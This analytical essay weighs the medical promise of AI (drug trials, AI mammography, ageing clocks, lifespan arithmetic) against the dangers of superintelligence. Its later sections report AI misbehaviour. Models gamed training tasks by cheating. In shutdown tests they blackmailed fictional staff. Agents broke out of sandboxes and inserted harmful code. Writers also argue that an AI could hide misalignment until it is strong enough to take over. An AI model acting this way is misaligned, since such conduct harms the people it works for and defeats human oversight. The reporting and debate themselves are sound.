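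Even so, passing phase I more often could be valuable. Usually, 52% of drugs that enter phase I pass it, and 8.1% eventually win approval. If the phase I rate rose to 87.5% and success rates in later stages stayed the same, nearly 14% would win approval, more than the 12% Narasimhan hopes for. But the extra drugs that pass phase I might fail later, at greater expense. Khairil and colleagues put the chance of approval for drugs developed with AI at about 8% to 12%, roughly the usual range for the industry.

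The table shows what has happened to some of the best-known candidates. It draws on AIAIAI.FYI, Buntz, Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026), and IntuitionLabs, a software company that follows the field.

| Drug | Company | Disease | Outcome or current stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Dermatitis | Failed in phase IIa |
| EXS-21546 | Exscientia | Cancer | Discontinued |
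| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Failed to move beyond an early trial |
| SGR-2921 | Schrödinger | Blood cancers | Halted in 2025 after two treatment-related deaths |
| GB-0895 | Generate Biomedicines | Severe asthma | In phase III, main results expected from late 2028 |
| Rentosertib | Insilico Medicine | IPF | In phase III, main results expected in October 2029 |
| Zasocitinib | Takeda | Psoriasis | FDA decision expected in early 2027 |

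Of the drugs credited to AI, zasocitinib is the closest to approval. In its two main phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. That is a large benefit, but the case for calling zasocitinib an AI drug is weak. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against an already known target. Nimbus's head of research has said he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug".

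The FDA doesn't classify approved drugs by whether AI helped discover them, so there is no official list to settle such disputes. Khairil and colleagues refer to a limited number of approved "AI-assisted" treatments. This may not contradict AIAIAI.FYI's count of zero, since a company can use AI in developing a drug without using it to find the target or design the molecule.

### Screening, diagnosis and hospital care

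AI can help doctors without waiting for a new drug, and some of these tools have already been tested in large randomised trials. One of the largest involved about 106,000 women having routine breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) reports the full results. For half the women, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Usually, one radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. For the other half, two radiologists read every image without AI.

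Screening with AI detected 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, with no meaningful increase in false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. In a country short of radiologists, that reduction alone might make screening possible for many more women.

Finding more cancers helps only if finding them early improves patients' outcomes. Some breast cancers grow too slowly ever to cause harm, and treating them harms patients. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The AI group had 82, 12% fewer than the other group's 93, but the difference was not statistically significant.

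The trial's headline result was that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Finding harmless cancers also raises these percentages, because each is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. AI screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught several years early, and others may have been harmless. The trial doesn't show how many women's lives AI saved, if any.

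Microsoft's work on diagnosis is more dramatic but further from use with patients. In October 2026 the company published a study in *Science* of its MAI-DxO system. MAI-DxO and a group of generalist doctors each worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the doctors were right 36% of the time, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

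The doctors could use reference materials, which makes the comparison fairer. The gap was 47 percentage points on the hard cases and 33 on the typical ones. Hospitals see far more typical cases, so the smaller gap better indicates how much such a system could help.

A simulated case can test reasoning, but it leaves out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and refuse tests. A doctor can examine them and notice that they look much sicker than their test results suggest. A simulation also doesn't show what happens after the diagnosis. A correct diagnosis won't save a patient if the disease has no treatment, or if the doctor would have started the same treatment anyway. An unnecessary biopsy can injure a real person. To find out whether MAI-DxO improves health, researchers would have to let some doctors use it and others not, then compare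 how their patients fare.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reports a trial of a relatively simple AI system in nearly 16,000 hospital patients in Taiwan. The AI read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and estimated each patient's risk of dying. For half the patients, doctors received a warning when the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference of about one death for every 140 patients. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, so other hospitals need to repeat the trial, but it did measure deaths directly. The AI told doctors which patients to look at sooner but discovered nothing new about biology.

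### Ageing in cells, animals and people

AI-aided work on ageing is mostly at the laboratory stage. In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported experiments on cell reprogramming, in which a few proteins called Yamanaka factors turn adult cells back into something like embryonic stem cells. They used a specialised AI model to design new versions of two of these proteins. In human cells in a dish, the new versions raised the activity of stem-cell marker genes more than fiftyfold compared with the natural ones, and the treated cells repaired DNA damage better.

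That is a striking improvement in a tool, and it may help researchers grow replacement tissue, but it is much weaker evidence of progress against ageing. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its identity as a skin or heart cell, and such cells can form tumours in a living body. A treatment for ageing would have to make billions of cells younger at once, safely and without erasing their identities.

Other researchers use AI to look for drugs that kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but linger in the body and release inflammatory substances. Wong, Omori and colleagues, in *Discovering small-molecule senolytics with deep neural networks* (2023), trained a model on laboratory tests of about 2,300 compounds and used it to search more than 800,000 others. One compound it found reduced the number of senescent cells in the kidneys of old mice. The experiment didn't show that the mice lived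 longer.

The main human evidence comes from rentosertib. In September 2026 Feng Ren, Insilico's co-chief executive, said "We might have a chance to stop biological aging" (Vincent, 2026, *Insilico’s co-CEO hopes ‘we might have a chance to stop biological aging’*). He was referring to results from ageing clocks, statistical models that estimate a person's age from biological measurements. If a 60-year-old's blood proteins resemble those of a typical 65-year-old, a clock would put that person's biological age at about 65.

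In *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*, Zhavoronkov applied six aging clocks to blood samples from 42 of the 71 patients in the phase IIa trial. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that treated patients had lower estimated biological ages than those on placebo on all six clocks. The biggest effect came after four weeks, when some clocks put patients on 30 mg twice a day 2.7 to 3.5 years below their expected age. The Rundown's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients* (2026) gives nearly the same range but attributes it to the 60 mg group. Insilico's own summary gives three to four years, and up to six on certain clocks.

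The paper's peer reviewers found a basic problem with the ageing claim. IPF disturbs many of the blood proteins that clocks use, so a drug that only improved the lungs would still make patients look younger on those clocks. Illness does affect clocks this way. Aging-US's *AI tools uncover new link between idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and aging* describes a clock that estimated patients with severe COVID-19 to be older than they were. Zhavoronkov replied that changes in lung function were only weakly related to changes in biological age. One reviewer answered that lung capacity is an incomplete measure of health, so patients could have become healthier in ways it doesn't capture.

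The choice of patients may also have made the drug look better than it is. The analysis excluded patients who stopped treatment because of severe side effects, didn't agree to the blood tests, or had incomplete samples. The effect partly faded by week 12, although patients were still taking the drug, and the dose that helped the lungs most had a less consistent effect on the clocks. Zhavoronkov suggests that steadier drug levels in the blood might explain this difference between doses, but the reviewer thought it could equally be noise.

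The agreement between clocks is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said he found it convincing because the models share neither their features nor their training data. The reviewer pointed out that they use many of the same protein measurements and learned to predict similar outcomes. Zhavoronkov's team then randomly reshuffled the data many times to see how often chance alone would produce such results. The shuffled data gave an average of 0.15 statistically significant results, compared with 21 out of 54 in the real data. Something probably did change in the patients' blood, but the test can't distinguish slower ageing from healthier lungs.

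In response to the reviews, Insilico's researchers toned down their claims and presented the work mainly as a template for including ageing clocks in other trials. Ren's remark about stopping ageing came after that revision. A trial in people without lung disease would be a better test, and it would have to run long enough to show whether those who looked younger on the clocks also stayed healthier.

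### From discovery to fewer deaths

Researchers have shown that AI can help them find a plausible drug target and design a molecule that people can take, often faster than before. They haven't shown that AI picks targets more likely to help patients, and no AI-discovered drug has yet been shown to prevent deaths. The electrocardiogram trial did link AI to fewer deaths, but by helping doctors use treatments they already had. A cure for ageing is the furthest away, because nobody yet knows whether lowering a person's score on an ageing clock makes that person live longer.

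## How much longer could people live?

A cure for cancer would add about three years to the average life, and a cure for heart disease about four. Stopping ageing could in theory add more than a thousand years. All three estimates come from ordinary death statistics, though the last also depends on a treatment that does not exist. The amount of risk that the medical case for superintelligence could justify depends heavily on which of these gains superintelligence would bring.

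### Why curing a disease adds only a few years

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that adult death rates rise by a fixed proportion with each year of age. Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2019), in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, put the doubling time at about eight years. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits a Gompertz curve to the deaths of American men in the 2010s. On this curve, the yearly chance of death is 0.17% at 40, 0.95% at 60 and 5.2% at 80. The pattern works well at the ages when most people die, though some other species and perhaps very old people depart from it.

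Because the risk of death rises so fast with age, even large cuts in death rates would add little to the average lifespan. Halving the risk at every age would give each person the risk of someone eight years younger, adding about eight years to the average life. Halving it again would add only another eight. Curing a disease that caused a quarter of deaths at every age would add about 3.4 years, because the people saved would still be old and many would soon die of something else.

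Demographers can check this by deleting one cause of death from real mortality data and recalculating life expectancy. The table combines American figures from *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* with Chinese ones from *Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019*.

| Cause removed | Population | Years added to life expectancy at birth |
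|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | United States, 1999–2001 | Almost 4 |
| Cancer | United States, 1999–2001 | More than 3 |
| Cardiovascular disease | China, 2019 | 8.1 |
| Cancer | China, 2019 | 2.7 |
| Respiratory disease | China, 2019 | 0.9 |
| Diabetes | China, 2019 | 0.2 |

The Chinese figure for cardiovascular disease is higher partly because it includes strokes, which are very common there. Such calculations usually assume that a person saved from one disease then has the same risk of dying from other causes as anyone else of that age. This overestimates the years gained if people with bad hearts also tend to have bad kidneys, and underestimates them if whatever prevents heart attacks also prevents dementia.

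Amodei predicts 95% fewer cancer deaths. That would be one of the greatest achievements in the history of medicine, but it would raise life expectancy by only about three years. The gain would be much larger for the people who would otherwise have died of cancer. If they make up one in five of the population, an average gain of three years means about 15 years for each of them.

Curing the major diseases together would help less than most people expect. Olshansky says in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* that curing "all fatal diseases together" would give a life expectancy of about 90, though his calculation removed only cancer, cardiovascular disease and diabetes. The Gompertz curve gives a similar answer. Removing three-quarters of all deaths amounts to halving the hazard twice, which would raise a life expectancy of 75 to about 91.

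### Where the figure of 1,400 years comes from

Stopping ageing would flatten the Gompertz curve instead of lowering it. If the hazard stayed for ever at 0.07% a year, within Bostrom's range for healthy people in their early twenties, the share of people still alive after *t* years would be e^(−0.0007*t*). The average remaining life is the area under that curve, 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Bostrom's model of how much AI risk to accept starts from this figure.

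In a town of 10,000 such people, seven would die each year. If a newcomer replaced each one, it would take about 1,430 years for 10,000 people to die, so the average resident would live there for about that long. But lifespans would vary widely. About 7% of people would die within the first century and half within 990 years, while 3% would still be alive after 5,000.

Small differences in the starting hazard greatly change the estimate. Bostrom's range of 0.05% to 0.08% gives averages from 2,000 years down to 1,250. In *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation with Swiss death rates. With the hazard fixed at its level at age 20, half of the population would still be alive after 1,992 years, which implies an average of almost 2,900. With the hazard of an eight-year-old, it would take more than 10,000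 years for half of the population to die. These figures convert the death rates of healthy young people into years and are not forecasts.

The largest assumption behind the 1,400 years is that treatment halts ageing completely. On the curve for American men, the average 30-year-old dies at about 80. If ageing ran at half speed from age 30 on, he would die at about 114. Even if it ran at a tenth of its present speed, he would die at about 280, gaining less than a fifth of the years that a complete halt would add.

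Old people would also have to benefit, and halting ageing wouldn't be enough for them. Freezing an 80-year-old man's annual risk of death at 5.2% would give him about 19 more years, roughly twice what he can expect now. To get the full 1,400 years, he would need treatment that returned his risk to what it was at 20. Bostrom has this kind of rejuvenation in mind, including regrowing neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease, though Amodei is less hopeful about reversing that damage.

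The calculation also assumes that people die from accidents, suicide and violence at the same rate as young adults in rich countries today. Bostrom considers this conservative, because superintelligence might make such deaths rarer too. But statistics from a normal year leave out rare disasters. An extra 1-in-1,000 chance each year of dying in a great war or pandemic would reduce the average to under 600 years.

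Finally, a constant hazard holds only if nothing new goes wrong in a body that has been alive for centuries. Efimov and colleagues modelled one possible problem, the random mutations that build up in the body's cells. The liver can replace cells that die from them, but neurons and heart muscle cells hardly divide, so in the model the brain or heart eventually has too few cells left to work. They estimated that even if medicine cured every other part of ageing, half of people would die by an age between 146 and 194.

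That range depends on rough estimates of how often a mutation kills a cell and how many cells an organ can lose. The model also excludes large-scale cell replacement, one of the treatments people hope superintelligence would develop. In BBC Science Focus' *We've found the true limit on how long humans can live*, João Pedro de Magalhães, who studies ageing at the University of Birmingham, called any limit based on mutations alone highly speculative. He suspects that ageing comes more from how cells are programmed than from damage, and suggests that reprogramming them could let people live for 20,000 years. But an average lifespan of 20,000 years requires a yearly risk of death of 0.005%, less than a tenth of the 0.07% that young adults face now. Even with a treatment for ageing, accidents and violence would have to become much rarer to reach that level.

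### Is there a limit to lifespan?

Olshansky and three colleagues argued in *Nature Aging* in 2024 that radical life extension is implausible this century. By "radical" they meant life expectancy rising by about 0.3 years each year, a very modest goal next to 1,400 years. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* describes their data, which came from the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries where people live especially long. Gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly since 1990. On average, only 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born now would reach 100. Hong Kong had the highest figures, at 12.8% and 4.4%.

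The researchers also calculated how much death rates would have to fall to add one more year to life expectancy. Raising men's from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut, close to the 8% that the Gompertz curve implies. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut, which is surprisingly high by the same standard. Olshansky believes the slowdown confirms his team's 1990 prediction that life expectancy would level off at about 85. He thinks medicine has already prevented most early deaths, and that most of the remaining deaths come from ageing.

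Gains in life expectancy can also slow because they come in waves, as Swiss Re's *The future of life expectancy*, written for insurers, argues. The last big wave came from better heart treatment and less smoking, and ended in about 2010. The next might come from cancer medicine. Life expectancy could also rise somewhat without new science. Among the richest 1% of Americans in 2014, women could already expect to live to 89 and men to 87, though some of their advantage over other Americans may exist because ill health makes people poorer.

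None of this establishes a maximum age. The longest life on record is the 122 years credited to Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997. *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) reports that maximum lifespan didn't change between 1990 and 2019, while the average rose. Demographers disagree about whether the risk of death keeps climbing at extreme ages or levels off. If it levels off, people could in principle live past any given age.

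Patricio and Missov (2026), in *Rescheduled, not redefined*, found evidence of a plateau in twelve populations, using data on people born between about 1840 and 1910. The age at which it begins rose by about a quarter of a year with each birth year and now appears to be beyond 108. They think earlier studies disagreed partly because those studies looked at fixed ages while the plateau was moving to later ages. Gavrilov and Gavrilova suspect that false ages create the appearance of a plateau. When they checked American records for people born in 1900, they couldn't confirm the age of 35% of those listed as dying at 109 or older. After they removed the doubtful cases, the hazard kept rising with age. Patricio and Missov used official registers without checking individual ages, so their result doesn't settle this objection.

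The dispute has limited bearing on radical life extension because, even on the plateau, a person has only a roughly even chance of surviving each year. Someone aged 110 would have about one chance in a trillion of reaching 150. The annual hazard on the plateau is about 0.7, which implies an average remaining life of 1.4 years. Bostrom's formula gives a thousand times as long because he assumes a hazard a thousand times lower.

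Aubrey de Grey, who has campaigned for research on reversing ageing since the early 2000s, accepts Olshansky's data but says the paper gives no reason to think breakthroughs against ageing are implausible. He is right that the data can't show this, because death rates from 1990 to 2019 reflect the medicine of those years, which had no treatment that slowed ageing. Olshansky and his colleagues themselves wrote that the limits "are not brick walls for longevity".

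The data do refute the more modest hope that ordinary medical progress will gradually carry people past 100. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) describes broad agreement that further progress depends on slowing ageing itself. The biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. Austad says the 2024 paper changes nothing, because the two always agreed that he could win only after a breakthrough in the biology of ageing.

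### Could medicine outrun ageing?

People now alive might not need a complete cure for ageing if treatments improved quickly enough. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) defined "actuarial escape velocity" as how fast death rates at each age must fall to keep a person's remaining life expectancy from shrinking with age. This rate equals the increase in the risk of death from one year of age to the next, which he put at about 10%.

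On the curve for American men, an 80-year-old has a 5.2% chance of dying within a year, which would normally rise to 5.7% at 81. If medical progress cut the death rate of 81-year-olds by 8% during that year, his risk would stay at 5.2%. If this continued every year, his risk would never rise, and faster progress would make it fall.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to reach "longevity escape velocity" by about the early 2030s, uses a looser definition, in which medicine adds at least a year to life expectancy for every year that passes. That is more than an old person needs to keep their remaining life expectancy from falling. An 80-year-old man who survives to 81 loses only about half a year of remaining life expectancy, because he has escaped the risk of dying at 80.

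De Grey's best argument is that the early treatments don't have to be very good. A 30% increase in healthy lifespan would give the first patients about 20 more years, in which researchers could develop better treatments, which would in turn give them time to develop the next ones. People slightly too old would gain a few frail decades, while those a little younger would never become frail. If death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, he estimated, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150.

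Escape velocity would be extremely hard to reach. American cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, and the death rate from all causes combined would have to fall four or five times as fast, without a long interruption. Accidents would also have to become rarer, or the average lifespan would eventually settle near the 1,400 years of the simpler calculation. Slow clinical trials are another obstacle.

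De Grey's timetable was partly wrong. In 2004 he said researchers had a high probability of tripling the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years if they received about $100 million a year. They didn't receive that funding, and they hadn't achieved the result by 2014. He was more cautious about treatments for people, saying that effective ones were probably at least 25 years away and possibly 100.

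Amodei suggests that lifespan could double to about 150 years, after which escape velocity might be possible, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it. He notes that average life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would be "on trend" for the century of progress that he thinks AI could compress into 5 to 10 years. At Davos, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said the forecast applies if one believes that human scientists would have needed 100 years to double the average lifespan.

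The trend gives little reason to expect a life expectancy of 150. The twentieth century added 35 years, and another 35 would bring it to 110. Much of the earlier gain also came from saving children, which can happen only once. To get from 75 to 150 just by lowering death rates, doctors would have to cut them at every age to about one six-hundredth of their present level. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing is biologically different from preventing early deaths, but he argues that smooth trends often combine very different kinds of progress and that human science would probably find a way to continue this one. Olshansky's data, however, show that the rise in life expectancy had already slowed.

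Amodei has better evidence from animals. Some drugs increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and some turtles live for 200 years. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* adds that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. These results show that there is no universal pace of ageing. On the curve for American men, slowing ageing by about 70% from age 30 would raise the average lifespan to 150.

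It is much less clear how far results in short-lived animals apply to people. De Grey himself argued that drugs which imitate the effects of eating less would add about the same number of years to a long-lived species as to a short-lived one, which is a far smaller percentage of its lifespan. Even a successful treatment would take a long time to prove. Amodei points out that researchers could double the human lifespan within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years and not yet know it.

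### Longer life or longer health?

Many researchers on ageing aim for more years of good health rather than much longer lives. De Grey's 2004 essay was partly a reply to biologists such as David Sinclair, who thought medicine could extend human life only modestly, perhaps by 30%, though that would still be more than 20 years. Olshansky now wants medicine to "declare victory" in extending life and concentrate on health. He worries that treating one disease at a time keeps people alive long enough to become frail or develop dementia. He cites an estimate that one extra year of healthy life would be worth at least $38 trillion.

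Olshansky and de Grey both think scientists can modify ageing itself and want treatments that do so, so they support much of the same research. They disagree about how large the effect will be. Matt Kaeberlein, another prominent researcher, thinks people can live to 120 or 130 at most without treatments that alter ageing, and that whole populations could average close to 100 with healthier lives and surroundings. He thinks going much beyond that would require treating ageing, but that this alone would not be enough.

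It would be hard to make people much healthier without also lengthening their lives. If a treatment gave 80-year-olds the bodies of 60-year-olds, their yearly risk of death would presumably fall from 5.2% to about 1%, at US death rates, and they would live about 13 years longer even if they then aged normally. But treatments for arthritis or deafness could improve old age while adding few years, because those conditions disable far more people than they kill.

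## Why could the same systems endanger everyone?

The abilities an AI would need to end ageing would also make it dangerous. It would have to understand the human body better than any biologist, plan research over many years and run laboratories through a computer. Anyone directing such a system could use those abilities to do harm on the same scale, and so could the system itself if nobody controlled it.

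In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats the definition of powerful AI from *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he described it curing diseases, and asks what else it could do. He imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would have to work out what they want and who commands them.

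Sometimes the same research could both help and endanger people. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and medicines built with the opposite handedness might last longer in the body. But in 2024 a group of scientists warned that whole organisms built this way might spread unchecked, because existing life might be unable to break them down. Nobody can make such an organism yet. The scientists thought it could plausibly take one to a few decades, and Amodei fears that a sufficiently powerful AI would make one much sooner.

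The danger could also arrive before the cures. A drug must go through years of trials to show that it is safe and effective, while a weapon needs neither trials nor consent. Amodei adds that attack is easier than defence in biology, because an infection spreads by itself while vaccines and treatments have to reach huge numbers of people quickly.

### Harm on someone's orders

The few people with the skill to cause a deadly epidemic rarely want to. They tend to have long training, good careers and a lot to lose. Amodei worries that AI will give the same skill to people who have the motive but not the training. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might already double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas, though if that chance was very small to begin with, it would still be small.

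He thinks the best objection is that few such people would have the patience for a project lasting months, and he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible. But the motive has to arise only once. The attacks he describes could kill millions, though an attack would have to be much worse to be an existential catastrophe.

Defenders disagree about where to stop misuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, because the harm depends on what the user does next. They would rather screen purchases of dangerous materials. Amodei supports screening too, but in addition to safeguards on the models. Anthropic's filter for blocking dangerous biological answers accounts for nearly 5% of the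 cost of running some models. A competitor could save that money by not running such a filter.

Amodei worries much more about governments and other powerful organisations. Dictators currently depend on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. A regime with autonomous weapons and AI surveillance could do without these people, so it might never fall. If it also controlled the rest of the world, that would be an existential catastrophe. Medicine that extends life could increase this danger, because old age has removed many dictators whom nobody could overthrow.

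### The argument from misalignment

Misalignment would be a danger even if everyone giving the orders meant well. The argument has four premises:

1. Companies will build AI that greatly exceeds human abilities.
2. Its goals may differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. Most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown.
4. People could not correct it in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all four with great confidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, makes the same case in *The Problem*. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon. By contrast, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).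 Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to LeCun, but they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative rather than impossible.

The argument needs all four premises to be true, so a little doubt about each greatly lowers the chance of disaster. That chance is about 90% if each premise is about 97% likely given the ones before it, but about 6% if each is 50% likely. Even someone who thinks the pessimists are badly overconfident could therefore estimate a risk that few people would accept from a new medicine.

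### Will anyone build such systems?

MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch, without studying human games, and within three days could beat any human. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Companies expect enormous profits from more capable AI and increasingly use AI to develop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people have always extended their abilities with tools, so AI should be compared with a person using AI. They expect machines to leave people far behind only in a few tasks, such as chess, where speed matters a lot. In most others, they think skilled people already perform close to the best possible level because the outcomes are partly random. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading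 people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that these predictions have already proved false or soon will.

AI's progress in mathematics supports the pessimists' case. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Mills reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved it by November 2026. In October, LeCun said that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development (quoted in 박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those exceptions weaken his point, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software.

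None of this guarantees superintelligence. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, still calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). But anyone who expects AI to cure most diseases within a decade already accepts most of this premise.

### Would its goals be the wrong ones?

AI companies train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well, rather than by writing goals into it, and nobody can read those numbers to learn how it will behave in new situations. MIRI compares this process to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until junk food became available. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful might pursue a goal that merely coincided with helpfulness during training. Greater intelligence would not necessarily fix this,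 since Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

The comparison with evolution has weaknesses. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and change course. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun would go further and design AI around explicit objectives with built-in guardrails, which he says would make it about as safe as an aeroplane. That may be a good design, but companies did not use it to build the models that now worry their own staff.

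Amodei bases his objection on experience with current models. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, and he thinks later training mostly selects among the humanlike characters they have absorbed. He therefore doesn't think training would naturally produce an AI obsessed with one alien goal. But this doesn't entirely reassure him, because many humanlike characters are dangerous. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude from a moral idea about the treatment of animals that killing people is justified.

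In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers fixed the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the tasks. The fix was simple, but so strange that nobody would have derived it from theory, and Amodei expects training to contain a vast number of similar traps. Marks, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), said the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

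### Would it seek power?

An AI whose goal was to push a ball up a hill would have a reason to remove anyone in its way and to avoid being switched off, since either could stop it. Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal, including curing cancer.

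LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argued that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct or urge to dominate. He has also said that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss, as The Decoder reported. This is a good answer to people who assume that intelligence brings ambition, but not to MIRI, whose argument doesn't depend on instinct. A chess program, for example, protects its queen without fear, because players who keep their queen win more often.

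A better objection, from Amodei, is that the argument assumes an AI pursues one goal by whatever means work, while real models also learn habits about how to do a task. He thinks the pessimists have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people would notice a dangerous system early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. But the owner would not notice the danger in a system that behaved well whenever it was observed.

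Until recently, most evidence on this point came from staged experiments. When researchers told Claude it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible, and models from other major companies often did the same. Critics said the researchers had designed scenarios that practically prompted the blackmail. Amodei replies that ordinary training could contain equally suggestive situations by accident.

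The incidents of summer 2026 are harder to dismiss because they affected real computers. During testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's internal systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Researchers later found that the agents had built their own message board. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during tests of hacking ability. Models tried, for example, to invent people online and to slip harmful code into open-source software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the 19, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

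*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test models. Leaks explain how the models got out, but not why they did. Still, an agent could break rules to finish a hacking exercise without wanting to rule the world. Such behaviour supports the idea that agents seek extra resources when these help with a task, but it is little evidence of how far they would go. The figure of 19 is also hard to interpret without the total number of tests, since it would be alarming in 20 tests and much less so in 20,000.

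### Could people correct it in time?

MIRI thinks nobody will get to study a superintelligence's failure the way engineers studied crashes to make aeroplanes safer. A misaligned AI too weak to win a conflict with humanity would have a good reason to behave well until it was strong enough, so people might not discover the misalignment until it was too late to act. MIRI asks readers to imagine a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people, and so do nearly 200 years of thinking every week. In a war with a superintelligence, humanity would be like an eleventh-century army facing a modern one.

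The same bottlenecks that slow medical research would slow such a nation. MIRI concedes that a car 100 times as fast doesn't make shopping 100 times as fast. But it expects a superintelligence to get by with fewer tests, as designers of space probes do, and to work with tiny machines or microbes because they allow quick experiments. Kraus doubts that this would make inventing new weapons easy, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

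Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that a capable AI need not be powerful, because people can give it access only to what its task requires, install automatic cut-offs, make its actions reversible and use simpler AI systems to watch it. They also expect organisations to hand over important decisions slowly, after a system has proved reliable on lesser ones. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such control is enough without alignment. A balance of power among many AIs may not help much either. Amodei notes that companies use similar training methods, so their models could fail in similar ways at the same time.

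The weakest part of the pessimists' case is the sharp line between AI that is safe to study and AI that can kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare crossing it to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus objects that they don't explain why the line should be so sharp. If AI's abilities grow gradually, people should see many serious but survivable failures and learn from them.

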